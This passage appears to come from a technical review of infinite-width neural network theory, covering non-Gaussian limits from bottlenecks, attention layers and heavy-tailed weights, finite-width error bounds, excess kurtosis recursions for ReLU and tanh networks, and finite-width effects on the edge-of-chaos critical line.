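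Evidence that the Gaussian approximation holds at a particular width has to come from outside the limit theorems. Sitzmann and colleagues initialized a six-layer SIREN with 2048 neurons per hidden layer and fed it 256 inputs between −1 and 1. Its pre-activation histograms matched the predicted Gaussian almost perfectly. This supports the approximation at width 2048 but doesn't show whether it holds at width 64. A later survey, *Implicit Neural Representations* (2026), describes the pre-activations of a SIREN as approximately normal.

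## Wide networks whose limit is not Gaussian

The limit theorems require weights with finite variance and a conditional variance Q that converges to a constant as the layers widen. Some networks violate one of these conditions at every width. Their pre-activations still converge in distribution, but the limit is not Gaussian.

Q can stay random when the depth grows in proportion to the width, or when one layer remains narrow while the others widen.

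### A layer that stays narrow

Engineers sometimes deliberately include a narrow layer, called a bottleneck. An autoencoder, for example, is trained to reconstruct its input after passing it through a small number of neurons. Agrawal, Papamarkou and Hinkle (2020), in *Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks are Deep Gaussian Processes*, derived the limit in which every hidden layer widens except one or more bottlenecks.

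Suppose a single bottleneck has H neurons. The layers below it are infinitely wide, so its pre-activations are H independent draws from a Gaussian process. The conditional covariance matrix Q_ab of the next layer averages over only H neurons, so it remains random however wide the other layers become. Given the bottleneck values, the layers above form an ordinary wide network with those H values as input, and its output is a Gaussian process. The whole network is therefore a composition of Gaussian processes. Much of the proof shows that the limit of the composed networks equals the composition of their limits, which requires the upper part of the network to converge sufficiently uniformly over its inputs.

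In the earlier ReLU example with σ_w² = 2 and no biases, Q has mean 1 and variance 5/H after the bottleneck, and the wide layers above leave it unchanged. The output is a mixture of Gaussians. Excess kurtosis, E[z⁴]/E[z²]² − 3, is a common measure of departure from a Gaussian. It is zero for a Gaussian variable and positive when extreme values are more common. Here it equals 3 Var(Q)/E[Q]² = 15/H. With a bottleneck of 10 neurons, the excess kurtosis is 1.5, and widening the other layers does not reduce it.

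In this example, two output neurons are uncorrelated, but the formula of Agrawal and colleagues gives a correlation of 5/(2H + 15) between their squares, which is 0.14 for a bottleneck of H = 10 neurons and 0.02 for H = 100. They also proved that the ordinary Gaussian limit returns as a single bottleneck widens. To check their general formula, they drew a million samples for each bottleneck width from 1 to 10, and the estimates agreed with it to within one standard error. The samples came from the limiting process, so this check does not measure how quickly real networks approach the limit.

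The usual kernel recursion holds up to the bottleneck, restarts there from the random matrix Q_ab, and continues through the later layers. The Edge of Chaos maps therefore still apply once the bottleneck values are known.

For tanh, iterating the variance and correlation maps leads to the same limits q* and c* from almost any starting point. As a result, the outputs many layers after the bottleneck have the same distribution as in a network without one, as Agrawal and colleagues proved.

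The ReLU variance map is a straight line, so it can preserve random differences in variance. If the biases have positive variance and σ_w² is above 2, these differences grow as fast as the variance itself. Many layers after the bottleneck, the outputs for two inputs are nearly proportional to √Q_1 g and √Q_2 g, where g is the same Gaussian variable but Q_1 and Q_2 are different random variances. The correlation between the squared outputs still depends on the angle between the inputs, even at infinite depth. Without a bottleneck, this correlation would be 1 for every pair of inputs.

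Agrawal and colleagues suggest that bottlenecks may therefore be vital for training very deep networks. They did not train any such networks to test this, and the required values of σ_w² lie in the range where outputs and gradients grow exponentially with depth.

The NTK theory still fails if we condition on the bottleneck values, because training changes a bottleneck neuron by order 1/√H. This change does not vanish as the other layers widen, so the kernel changes too. The earlier network with one hidden neuron is an extreme case.

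### Attention layers

Attention layers can have a non-Gaussian limit even when all their weight matrices grow. They are a central part of transformers, the networks behind most current language models. An attention layer processes a sequence of s positions, such as the words of a sentence, each represented by a list x^i of n numbers. It uses two random matrices, W^Q and W^K, to compute a score for every pair of positions:

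p_ij = (1/√n) (W^Q x^i) · (W^K x^j).

The softmax function converts the scores of position i into positive attention weights A_ij, which are proportional to exp(p_ij) and add up to 1. The output at position i is Σ_j A_ij v^j, where v^j is x^j multiplied by further random matrices. One set of these matrices is called a head, and a layer usually adds the outputs of several heads.

At initialization, the score is a sum of n uncorrelated products with mean zero, divided by √n. Its variance therefore stays of order 1, and the score converges to a Gaussian variable rather than a constant. Each head has only s² scores at any width, and all n coordinates of its output use the same ones, so widening the layer adds coordinates without averaging over the scores. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Infinite attention*, point out that this violates the condition on squares that rules out a shared random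 scale in the proof by Matthews and colleagues.

Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025), in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*, derived the limit for any finite number of heads. The scores are jointly Gaussian and independent of the limiting values of v^j, and scores from different heads are independent of each other. Given the scores, the output is Gaussian. If the positions are uncorrelated and all variances are 1, each coordinate of the output at position i has the conditional variance

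Q = Σ_heads Σ_j A_ij².

With two positions and one head, Q equals ½ when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 when one is much larger than the other. Over the Gaussian scores, Q has a mean of 0.64 and the output has an excess kurtosis of 0.12. The heads have independent scores, so with H heads the excess kurtosis is 0.12/H, or 0.015 for eight heads. The departure from a Gaussian is therefore small in this example, but it remains for any finite H.

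Sakai and colleagues tested their limit on sequences of four positions, with 50,000 random draws for each estimated distribution. With two heads, they measured the difference between the output distribution and the predicted one by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which fell steadily as the width grew through 16, 64, 256 and 1024. At width 256, the histograms also matched the prediction closely with 1 head and with 256 heads. The match held in a third test where each head had only 64 dimensions, as in many real transformers, although the theorem assumes that each head has the full width n.

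There are two ways to recover a Gaussian limit. Hron and colleagues let the number of heads go to infinity along with the width, and scaled the output weights to keep the variance finite. Averaging over heads then removes the randomness of the scores. If K_ij(x, x′) is the covariance between position i of one sequence and position j of another, the layer's output has the covariance

K′_ab(x, x′) = Σ_i Σ_j K_ij(x, x′) E[A_ai(x) A_bj(x′)].

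For softmax, the expectation has no convenient formula, so Hron and colleagues also studied layers that use the scores directly as attention weights. When all the variance constants are 1, these layers give K′_ab = K_ab Σ_i Σ_j K_ij².

Sakai and colleagues object that real attention layers typically have between 1 and 128 heads, far fewer than their width. A hundred heads may still be enough to make the distribution of a single output coordinate approximately Gaussian. In histograms by Hron and colleagues at width 1000, the output was clearly not Gaussian with one head but was close to Gaussian with 100.

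The other way is to divide the scores by n instead of √n, as Yang proposed. By the law of large numbers, each score then converges to a constant. Agazzi and colleagues proved that with this scaling the distance from the Gaussian limit is at most of order 1/√n, if the limiting Gaussian variables are not degenerate. However, if W^Q and W^K are independent, the scores converge to zero, so every attention weight becomes 1/s and the layer only averages over positions. Using the same matrix for both avoids this, but the attention weights are still fixed. Hron and colleagues proved that no fixed attention weights can reproduce the kernel of a convolutional layer for every input kernel, whereas random ones can.

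With finitely many heads and the standard scaling, the covariance formula still holds given the scores, but with the expectation of A_ai A_bj replaced by the average of these random products over the heads. This is enough to follow variances and correlations through one attention layer. In a stack of such layers, each layer's scores would depend on an already random kernel, so the recursion would produce a random sequence of matrices. Sakai and colleagues leave this case open.

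The NTK has the same difficulty here as in a network with a bottleneck. Hron and colleagues derived it for infinitely many attention heads. With a fixed number of heads, each attention score affects the network's output by an amount of order 1, so training can also change the scores by order 1. The kernel can therefore change during training, even conditional on the initial scores.

### Weights with infinite variance

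Bottlenecks and attention make Q random, but if the weights have infinite variance, Q is not finite. Standard initialization schemes don't use such weights, but researchers study them partly because training can produce heavy-tailed weights, where very large values are much more common than under a Gaussian.

The usual model for the weights is the symmetric stable distribution, whose characteristic function is exp(−σ^α |t|^α) with 0 < α ≤ 2. It is Gaussian for α = 2 and Cauchy for α = 1. When α < 2, the probability that a weight exceeds r in magnitude falls only as r^(−α) for large r, so the variance is infinite. A Cauchy variable exceeds ten times its median magnitude in about 6 percent of draws, while a Gaussian variable does so in fewer than one in ten billion draws.

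The sum of n independent stable variables has the characteristic function exp(−n σ^α |t|^α), which describes the same distribution stretched by a factor of n^(1/α). Adding more terms never makes it Gaussian. Suppose that a neuron divides its weighted sum by n^(1/α) instead of √n, and that its weights and bias are stable with scales σ_w and σ_b. Given the previous layer, its pre-activation is exactly stable, with characteristic function exp(−S |t|^α), where

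S = σ_w^α (1/n) Σ_j |φ(z_j)|^α + σ_b^α. *(exact at every width)*

S now has the role of Q. For tanh, the terms of the average are bounded, so S converges to a constant and the neurons become independent as the layers widen, as in the Gaussian case. *Deep Stable neural networks* (Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti, 2021) proves this for deep networks whose layers all widen together and whose activation functions grow more slowly than linearly. The convergence rate it obtains is slower than when the layers widen one at a time.

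For a single input, a recursion for S replaces the variance map. Several inputs are harder because their pre-activations have no covariances. Their joint characteristic function in the next layer is exp(−F), with

F(t_1, …, t_m) = σ_w^α E|Σ_a t_a φ(z(x_a))|^α + σ_b^α |Σ_a t_a|^α.

When α = 2, expanding the squares reduces F to the entries of an m × m matrix. This expansion isn't possible when α < 2, so the recursion has to track the whole function F across layers. The derivation of χ₁ also fails, because it relies on special properties of Gaussian variables.

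Conditioning partly recovers the Gaussian description. A symmetric stable variable with α below 2 has the same distribution as a Gaussian variable with random variance. Given these variances for all the weights and biases, each neuron's pre-activations are jointly Gaussian. But each neuron has its own weights, and therefore its own random covariance matrix, so describing a layer requires a distribution over covariance matrices rather than the single matrix used in the Gaussian theory.

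ReLU requires a different scaling because |φ(z)|^α has an infinite mean when z is stable. The average in S grows like log n, so the weighted sum has to be divided by (n log n)^(1/α). Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti (2022), in *Large-width asymptotics for ReLU neural networks with α-Stable initializations*, proved that a network with one hidden layer then has a stable limit, and also derived its NTK. Let w_j be the output weights, and let u_j and v_j be the hidden pre-activations for the inputs x and x′. With a learning rate of (log n)^(2/α), which offsets the logarithm in the scaling, the kernel is

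Θ(x, x′) = n^(−2/α) Σ_j [w_j² (x·x′) φ′(u_j) φ′(v_j) + φ(u_j) φ(v_j)].

The squared weights have an infinite mean, so a few neurons dominate this sum at every width. This dominance can be measured by squaring each neuron's share of Σ_j w_j² and adding the results. For Cauchy weights the total averages one half in the limit, the same as if two neurons contributed equally and the rest nothing. For Gaussian weights it is about 3/n.

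Favaro and colleagues proved that the kernel converges to a random matrix with a stable distribution of index α/2, so two infinitely wide networks with different initial weights have different kernels. Training still reduces the squared error exponentially with high probability if the training inputs are linearly independent and have length 1. For any probability p below 1, there is a rate λ₀ such that the error of any sufficiently wide network falls at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t) with probability at least p.

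It is not known whether conditioning on the initial kernel gives the full NTK theory, which also requires the kernel to stay constant during training. Favaro and colleagues proved that the part of the kernel containing φ(u_j) φ(v_j), which comes from training the output weights, changes by a vanishing amount. They could not prove this for the part containing w_j², which comes from training the hidden weights. If that part also stays constant, the linear training equation will hold for each network with its own random kernel.

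## Calculations of the distance from Gaussian at finite width

The pre-activations of a fully connected network with finite-variance weights become Gaussian as the width goes to infinity, but every actual network has a finite width. Upper bounds on the distance from Gaussian cover a broad class of networks. Calculating the fluctuations of Q directly gives the size and shape of the error, but only for simpler cases. Weights are Gaussian unless stated otherwise.

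### Bounds of order 1/√n

The Wasserstein-2 distance between two distributions is the smallest root mean squared difference between a variable with the first distribution and a variable with the second, over all possible joint distributions of the two variables. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event.

Total variation distance is more sensitive to fine detail than Wasserstein distance. Rounding a standard Gaussian variable to three decimal places moves it by at most 0.0005, so the Wasserstein distance between the original and rounded variables is at most 0.0005. The total variation distance is 1, its maximum, because the rounded variable always lands on a multiple of 0.001 and a Gaussian variable does so with probability 0.

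The first explicit rate for deep networks came from Basteri and Trevisan (2022), in *Quantitative Gaussian Approximation of Randomly Initialized Deep Neural Networks*. For any finite set of inputs and any activation function with bounded slope, they proved that the Wasserstein-2 distance between a neuron's pre-activations and their Gaussian limit is at most

C (1/√n_1 + 1/√n_2 + …),

with one term for each hidden layer below the neuron. The constant C depends on the activation function, the inputs and the depth, but not on the widths.

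Their proof goes through the layers in order and splits the error of each new layer into two parts. The first part arises because Q averages over n neurons instead of infinitely many. It is of order 1/√n and would be present even if the layer below were exactly Gaussian with independent neurons. The second part is the error already present in the layer below, which the activation function and the weights multiply by at most σ_w times the steepest slope of φ.

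The constant is explicit, so one can compare the bound with the actual error. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, σ_w² = 2, no biases, and a single input whose first-layer variance is 1, the bound is √(5/n), or 0.22 at width 100. The actual distance is about 0.015, according to the fourth-moment calculation described below.

The bound loosens quickly as layers are added. The proof uses the maximum slope of ReLU, which is 1, so the error carried over from earlier layers grows by a factor of √2 per layer, although the mean squared slope is only one half. After eight hidden layers of width 100, the bound is 8.1, which is uninformative because two variables with mean 0 and variance 1 are never more than √2 apart in this distance.

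The constant also has the smallest positive eigenvalue of the kernel matrix in its denominator. For two inputs whose pre-activations have variance 1 and correlation 0.99, the eigenvalues are 1.99 and 0.01, and the smaller one corresponds to their difference. A fluctuation in Q that is negligible relative to a variance of 1 can be large relative to 0.01.

### Why the error is usually of order 1/n

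Basteri and Trevisan's simulations suggested a faster rate than 1/√n. Given Q, a pre-activation equals √Q g, where g is a standard Gaussian variable, and its limit is √q g. The obvious way to pair them is to use the same g in both, which gives a difference of (√Q − √q) g. The typical size of this difference is about the standard deviation of Q divided by 2√q, so this pairing gives the 1/√n rate.

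The pairing is wasteful because it compares the networks one at a time. The distribution over all random draws mixes networks with large Q and networks with small Q, and their effects partly cancel. Write q̄ for the mean of Q and expand the characteristic function around it:

E[exp(−t²Q/2)] = exp(−t²q̄/2) · (1 + t⁴ Var(Q)/8 + smaller terms).

The term linear in Q − q̄ has mean zero and vanishes. The remaining term is proportional to Var(Q), which is of order 1/n at fixed depth. The mean q̄ also differs from the infinite-width variance by at most order 1/n.

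Trevisan (2023), in *Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Weights are Very Close to Gaussian*, proved the rate 1/n for Wasserstein distances when the limiting kernel matrix is invertible. Celli and Peccati (2025), in *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks*, extended this rate to total variation and to a wider class of activation functions, for networks whose hidden layers have comparable widths. Their general bound has two terms that match the calculation above. One measures how far the mean of the conditional covariance matrix is from the kernel, and the other is an average of the matrix's squared fluctuations. Both are of order 1/n.

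Invertibility is a mild condition. Celli and Peccati note that for a continuous activation function that is not a polynomial, the matrix is invertible if the network has biases and the inputs are distinct. Without biases, no input may be a multiple of another. Invertibility guarantees the rate, but the constant can be large because nearly identical inputs produce a nearly singular matrix.

The rate cannot be improved in general. For a single input, *Quantitative CLTs in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives a matching lower bound of order 1/n, as Celli and Peccati report. The bound holds even against a Gaussian with exactly the network's variance, so the remaining error is in the shape of the distribution, and adjusting the predicted variance does not remove it.

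### How the bounds depend on the number of inputs

A kernel matrix for m inputs has m² entries, so its total fluctuation grows in proportion to m. In Basteri and Trevisan's constant, this fluctuation is divided by the square root of the smallest positive eigenvalue. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* shows that for one hidden layer, a polynomial activation function and a regular grid of inputs, this eigenvalue also grows in proportion to m. The constant is then of order √m, which gives the earlier √(m/n) bound.

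The eigenvalue grows because the kernel matrix of a polynomial network has bounded rank. Its eigenvalues add up to the sum of the m variances, and this total grows with m while the number of positive eigenvalues stays fixed. ReLU and tanh usually give full-rank matrices, which spread the total over m eigenvalues. The smallest then cannot exceed the average variance, so it does not grow with m. For these networks the constant grows at least in proportion to m, and the bound is informative only when the width exceeds roughly m², or 100 million neurons per layer for 10,000 training images. Nothing suggests that networks must be this wide to be close to Gaussian.

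Another drawback of singular kernels is that, according to the paper, the faster rate of 1/n requires an invertible kernel matrix. A polynomial network's kernel matrix is singular once there are enough inputs, and the best known rate in that case is still 1/√n.

### Other weights and other architectures

The randomness of Q is one source of error, and non-Gaussian weights add another. If the weights of a ReLU network are skewed (their third moment is not zero), the third moment of a second-layer pre-activation is of order 1/√n, so no bound that covers such weights can shrink faster than 1/√n.

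Symmetric weights avoid the skew, and if their tails are lighter than a Gaussian's, they can also bring the output closer to Gaussian, because the lighter tails partly offset the randomness of Q. In the ReLU example with one hidden layer and Gaussian first-layer pre-activations, the excess kurtosis of the output is (6 E[ω⁴] − 3)/n, where ω is an output weight scaled to variance 1. This gives 15/n for Gaussian weights, 7.8/n for uniform weights and 3/n for weights that are 1 or −1 with equal probability.

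*Wide neural networks with general weights* proves bounds of order 1/√n for independent weights with enough finite moments, Gaussian biases and activation functions of bounded slope. For one input it uses the Kolmogorov distance, which compares only the probabilities of falling below a threshold, and the Wasserstein distance. For several inputs it uses the convex distance, which compares the probabilities of convex sets. These weaker distances are useful because a network with two-valued weights and no biases can output only finitely many values, so its total variation distance from a Gaussian is 1 at every width.

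Balasubramanian and Ross's bound needs no condition on the kernel, but it decreases slowly with the width n. Its exponent shrinks by a factor of six with each hidden layer, so the rate is close to n^(−1/6) for one hidden layer and n^(−1/36) for two. At a width of one million, n^(−1/36) is 0.68. They attribute the slow rate to their method, which smooths the comparison again at every layer, and presume the optimal rate is 1/√n.

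*Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses Lindeberg's replacement method to extend the bounds to non-Gaussian weights, with explicit bounds in Wasserstein-2 distance. *Normal approximation of Random Gaussian Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the weights Gaussian but extends the bounds to some activation functions with unbounded slope.

Agazzi and colleagues obtained the rate 1/√n for Tensor Programs as well as for the attention layers described earlier. They feed the same standard Gaussian noise into the finite program and its Gaussian limit at each matrix multiplication, so the two differ only through their conditional means and covariances. These are functions of averages over neurons, which converge at the rate 1/√n by the law of large numbers. The same kind of pairing made Basteri and Trevisan's bound loose, so the true rate may well be faster.

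| Result | Weights and network | Main condition | Distance | Order of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basteri and Trevisan | Gaussian, fully connected | Bounded slope | Wasserstein-2 | 1/√n |
| Celli and Peccati | Gaussian, fully connected | Invertible kernel | Total variation, Wasserstein-2 | 1/n |
| *Wide neural networks with general weights* | General, fully connected | Bounded slope; more for several inputs | Kolmogorov, Wasserstein, convex | 1/√n |
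| Balasubramanian and Ross | General, fully connected | Bounded slope | Wasserstein-1 | Nearly n^(−1/6), n^(−1/36), … |
| Agazzi and colleagues | Gaussian, Tensor Programs | Bounded slope | Wasserstein | 1/√n |

### The excess kurtosis of a ReLU network

An upper bound can be far above the error it limits. With Gaussian weights, conditioning on Q gives the error directly. Given Q, a pre-activation z is Gaussian with mean zero, so its second and fourth moments are Q and 3Q². Averaging over Q gives the formula used earlier for bottlenecks:

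E[z⁴]/E[z²]² − 3 = 3 E[Q²]/E[Q]² − 3 = 3 Var(Q)/E[Q]². *(exact at every width)*

The excess kurtosis is never negative, so randomness in Q always makes extreme values more common. We still need to calculate the variance of Q.

For ReLU with σ_w² = 2 and no biases, this takes only a few lines. Let Q be the conditional variance in one layer and Q′ the conditional variance in the next. Each pre-activation in the first of these layers is √Q g_j, where the g_j are independent standard Gaussians. ReLU lets the positive factor √Q pass through unchanged, so

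Q′ = Q · A, with A = (2/n) Σ_j max(0, g_j)².

The factor A is independent of Q. As in the earlier ReLU example, it has mean 1 and variance 5/n. Therefore E[Q′] = E[Q] and E[Q′²] = (1 + 5/n) E[Q²].

Let k be the number of hidden layers below the neuron, so that k = 0 in the first layer, where the pre-activations are exactly Gaussian. Applying the step k times gives the formula that Nica and Ortmann state, and which they trace to earlier work by Hanin and Nica:

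excess kurtosis = 3[(1 + 5/n)^k − 1]. *(exact at every width)*

| Hidden layers below, k | n = 100 | n = 1000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.0015 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.030 | 0.0030 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.060 | 0.0060 |
| 8 | 1.43 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| 100 | about 390 | 1.94 | 0.15 |

When k is much smaller than n, the formula is close to 15k/n. The error therefore depends on the ratio of depth to width, and a width of 1000 may be enough for a shallow network but too small for a deep one. To keep the excess kurtosis of a ReLU network below 0.1, the width must be about 150 times the number of hidden layers, which means 300 neurons per layer with two hidden layers and 15,000 with a hundred.

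σ_w² does not affect the excess kurtosis here. Changing σ_w² multiplies Q by a constant in every layer, and the excess kurtosis depends only on the relative size of the fluctuations in Q.

### Why tanh networks behave differently

A ReLU network passes the whole of Q on to the next layer, together with all the fluctuations that earlier layers have added. Other activation functions may pass on only part of them. Given Q_ℓ, the next conditional variance Q_{ℓ+1} is an average over n independent neurons. Its conditional mean is V(Q_ℓ), where V is the variance map. Splitting the variance into the part within each value of Q_ℓ and the part between values gives

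Var(Q_{ℓ+1}) = (1/n) E[s(Q_ℓ)] + Var(V(Q_ℓ)), *(exact at every width)*

where s(Q) is the variance of σ_w² φ(√Q g)². The term with s is the noise that each layer adds by averaging over finitely many neurons. The other term is the noise inherited from below. When the fluctuations are small, a straight line with slope V′ approximates the variance map, and

Var(Q_{ℓ+1}) ≈ s(q)/n + V′(q)² Var(Q_ℓ).

Nica and Ortmann derive the version for several inputs, which replaces Var(Q) with the covariances between all entries of the conditional covariance matrix. They credit Sho Yaida with the first recursion of this type, in 2020. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* developed the recursion at a physicist's level of rigour, and Hanin later proved the single-input version.

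The slope V′ separates the two activation functions. For ReLU with σ_w² = 2 it is exactly 1, so every layer keeps all the inherited variance and adds its own. For the tanh network on the Edge of Chaos with σ_w² = 1.46 and σ_b² = 0.013, the slope at q* is 0.66, so the variance map pulls Q back toward q*, as described earlier. Each layer keeps only 43 percent of the inherited variance, and the total levels off where the noise added equals the noise lost:

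Var(Q) ≈ s(q*) / (n (1 − V′(q*)²)).

Numerically, s(q*) is about 0.090, so the variance of Q settles near 0.16/n and the excess kurtosis near 5.1/n. If the first-layer variance is already q*, the excess kurtosis at width 100 is about 0.03 after one hidden layer, 0.04 after two, and 0.05 from the fourth onward. In a ReLU network of the same width, the excess kurtosis exceeds 1 within eight hidden layers.

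The fluctuations can level off even when the activation function is unbounded. In a wide ReLU network with positive bias variance and σ_w² below 2, they level off because the slope of the variance map is σ_w²/2, which is less than 1. But such a network is in the ordered phase, where all inputs become alike.

Conversely, tanh accumulates fluctuations at the zero-bias end of its critical line, where σ_w² = 1 and σ_b² = 0. For small variance q, tanh²(z) is about z² − (2/3)z⁴, so V(q) ≈ q − 2q², and q shrinks with depth k like 1/(2k). The slope V′ is then about 1 − 4q, or 1 − 2/k, which approaches 1 as depth increases.

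To find the excess kurtosis, follow the relative fluctuation r = n Var(Q)/q². Each layer adds 2, the relative variance of a squared Gaussian variable. The inherited part shrinks by the factor (1 − 4q)²/(1 − 2q)², or approximately 1 − 2/k. Trying r = ak gives

a(k + 1) = 2 + ak(1 − 2/k), so a = 2/3,

and the excess kurtosis is 3r/n = 2k/n. Without biases, therefore, the non-Gaussian part of a tanh network also grows with depth, though 7.5 times more slowly than for ReLU.

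| Network, each at its critical variance | Excess kurtosis for 1 ≪ k ≪ n |
|---|---|
| ReLU, no biases | 15k/n |
| Linear, no biases | 6k/n |
| Tanh, no biases | 2k/n |
| Tanh, σ_w² = 1.46 and σ_b² = 0.013 | 5.1/n |

The levelling off applies to one input at a time. For two very similar inputs, each layer multiplies the squared distance between their pre-activations by a random factor, which is an average over n neurons with a mean close to χ₁ and a variance of order 1/n. On the Edge of Chaos χ₁ is 1, so later layers don't correct a distance that is too large or too small, and its relative variance grows in proportion to k/n. So the difference between the two pre-activations can be clearly non-Gaussian deep in a tanh network even when each pre-activation alone remains close to Gaussian. The correlation map depends on their joint distribution, so testing only single pre-activations can miss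 the relevant error.

### The para-Gaussian correction

The fluctuations of Q determine the shape of the distribution as well as its fourth moment. In the expansion of the characteristic function, the leading correction to the Gaussian is the term with t⁴. Translating it back into a density, for a pre-activation scaled to variance 1 and with excess kurtosis κ₄, gives

(Gaussian density at x) · [1 + (κ₄/24)(x⁴ − 6x² + 3)].

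Nica and Ortmann call this the para-Gaussian law. The polynomial in brackets is positive near the centre, negative between about 0.74 and 2.33 standard deviations, and positive beyond that, so the true distribution has a higher peak, lower shoulders and heavier tails than a Gaussian of the same variance.

Integrating the absolute value of the correction term also gives the total variation distance from a Gaussian, which is about 0.058 κ₄ when the excess kurtosis κ₄ is small. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer of width 100, κ₄ is 0.15, so replacing the true distribution with a Gaussian changes the probability of any event by at most about 0.9 percentage points. At width 1000, the maximum change is about 0.09 points.

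Nica and Ortmann proved that the para-Gaussian law reduces the total variation error from order 1/n to order 1/n² for a fixed layer and any fixed set of neurons and inputs with an invertible kernel. The next terms of the expansion contain the third and fourth powers of the fluctuation Q − q̄, whose averages are both of order 1/n². The constant in front of 1/n² can be large, so the result does not guarantee an improvement in a narrow network.

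Using the law in a deep network requires the covariances of the entries of the conditional covariance matrix. Nica and Ortmann compute them recursively, using the para-Gaussian law of one layer to find the averages that determine the law of the next. Each step requires only Gaussian averages, because the para-Gaussian density is a Gaussian density times a polynomial. They also point to work by Lucia Celli, who obtained errors of order 1/n^r for every whole number r by adding more terms.

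The correction gives a valid density only while κ₄ is at most 4. Its polynomial factor is lowest at x² = 3, where it equals 1 − κ₄/4, so a larger κ₄ makes the density negative there. At width 100, a ReLU network reaches this limit after 18 hidden layers.

A linear network shows another way in which a first-order calculation can fail. Nica and Ortmann solved this case exactly for several inputs. Take σ_w² = 1, no biases and two orthogonal inputs with variance 1, and consider one neuron's response to the first input and a different neuron's response to the second. To first order in 1/n, the covariance of their squares is zero at every depth. The exact value is

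⅓[(1 + 2/n)^k + 2(1 − 1/n)^k − 3].

At width 32, this is 0.012 after four hidden layers and 1.56 after 32 hidden layers. Each square has variance 2 in the Gaussian limit, so a value of 1.56 means the two neurons are strongly dependent, even though they respond to unrelated inputs.

### A nearly Gaussian centre and heavy tails

Another line of research appears to contradict these small errors. *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level* (Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues, 2019) proved that the tails of pre-activations become heavier with each layer in networks with Gaussian weights and ReLU-like activation functions. Vladimirova and colleagues refined the description of these tails in 2021. The probability that a pre-activation in layer ℓ exceeds a large value t falls roughly like exp(−c t^(2/ℓ)) for some constant c. This rate is Gaussian in the first layer, exponential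 in the second, and slower still in later layers. The result holds at every finite width.

The exponent 2/ℓ arises because a pre-activation in layer ℓ contains products of ℓ Gaussian weights, one from each layer. The most likely way for such a product to reach a very large value t is for all ℓ factors to be moderately large at once, each about t^(1/ℓ), which has probability of order exp(−c t^(2/ℓ)).

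The two results describe different parts of the distribution. Convergence holds at a fixed value t as the width grows, while the tail theorem applies at a fixed width as t grows. In the ReLU example with one hidden layer, a very large pre-activation requires both a large g and a large Q. The most likely combination of the two gives a tail of roughly exp(−t√(n/2)), where t counts standard deviations. This exceeds the Gaussian tail only once t reaches order √n. At width 100 that means ten standard deviations or more, and a Gaussian variable exceeds ten standard deviations with a probability of about 10⁻²³.

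Smaller departures begin much closer to the centre. The fourth-cumulant correction doubles the density when κ₄x⁴/24 is about 1, at a distance of order n^(1/4). For width 100 and one hidden layer, the density at four standard deviations is about twice the Gaussian value, although the probability of every event can still be within one percentage point of its Gaussian value. The Edge of Chaos and NTK formulas use averages such as E[φ(u)φ(v)], to which rare values contribute little in a shallow, wide network.

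Bounded activation functions cannot produce these heavy tails. The outputs of tanh lie between −1 and 1, so Q never exceeds σ_w² + σ_b². In every layer, a pre-activation is therefore no more likely to exceed t in magnitude than a Gaussian variable with variance σ_w² + σ_b². For the tanh network on the Edge of Chaos, this upper bound on the variance is 1.47 and the typical variance is 0.30, so the tails can still be somewhat heavier than those of the limiting Gaussian.

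### When depth and width grow together

The rates above all apply at fixed depth. In a ReLU network whose depth grows in proportion to its width, the excess kurtosis does not vanish. If k/n tends to a constant τ, the exact formula gives a limiting excess kurtosis of 3(e^(5τ) − 1).

If the first-layer variance is 1, Q is the product of k independent factors A, so its logarithm is a sum of k independent terms. Each factor has mean 1 and variance 5/n, and its logarithm has mean about −5/(2n) and variance about 5/n. By the central limit theorem, log Q approaches a Gaussian with mean −5τ/2 and variance 5τ, so Q approaches a log-normal distribution. The pre-activations are a mixture of Gaussians at every width. Nica and Ortmann attribute the theorem to Hanin and Nica (2020).

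For a network with 100 hidden layers of width 1000, τ is 0.1. The mean of Q is 1, but its median is 0.78, and Q lies between about 0.2 and 3.1 in 95 percent of random draws. With 100 layers of width 100, the median falls to 0.08, and the mean stays at 1 only because a few draws have a very large Q. Setting σ_w² = 2 therefore preserves the variance averaged over many networks, but in a typical network of this shape the variance shrinks by a factor of twelve.

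The para-Gaussian law does not cover the regime where k/n is of order 1, because all the terms of the expansion in 1/n are then of similar size and no finite number of them is adequate.

The Gaussian limit can still hold when depth grows with width, but more slowly. For ReLU, the excess kurtosis tends to zero whenever k/n does. *Wide neural networks with general weights* proves a bound of order L/n for ReLU networks with Gaussian weights, one input and suitable variances. For general weights and activation functions, it guarantees a Gaussian limit only if the depth grows no faster than the cube root of log₂ n, which is 2.7 at a width of one million. According to the paper, this condition is not sharp in several special cases.

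## Calculations of how finite width changes the two theories

Finite width affects the two theories mainly through small errors that build up over many layers. Both theories replace averages over the n neurons of a layer with their expected values. The actual averages have relative errors of order 1/√n, which vary from one network to the next. Weights are again Gaussian unless stated otherwise.

### Conflicting results on the critical line

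Researchers have disagreed about whether finite width moves the critical line χ₁ = 1. Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021), in *The edge of chaos*, used methods from quantum field theory to add corrections to a Gaussian theory as a power series in the ratio of depth to width, which is treated as small. They calculated how the correlation between pre-activations in different layers decays with the distance between the layers. Finite width changed the depth scale of this decay, but not the weight variance at which the scale becomes infinite.

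They advised scepticism about this result because their series breaks down at the critical line and converges only for smaller weight variances, in part of the ordered phase. A shift to larger weight variances would therefore lie outside the range of the calculation.

Simulations in *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (Tamai, Okubo and colleagues, 2023) gave a different answer. The researchers measured how fast a tiny difference between two inputs grows or shrinks over 100,000 layers of a tanh network. In the narrowest networks, the difference shrank at every weight variance tested. In wider ones, it grew above a certain weight variance, which was close to the infinite-width value when the width was large. Narrow networks therefore need larger weights to become chaotic, and some may never do so.

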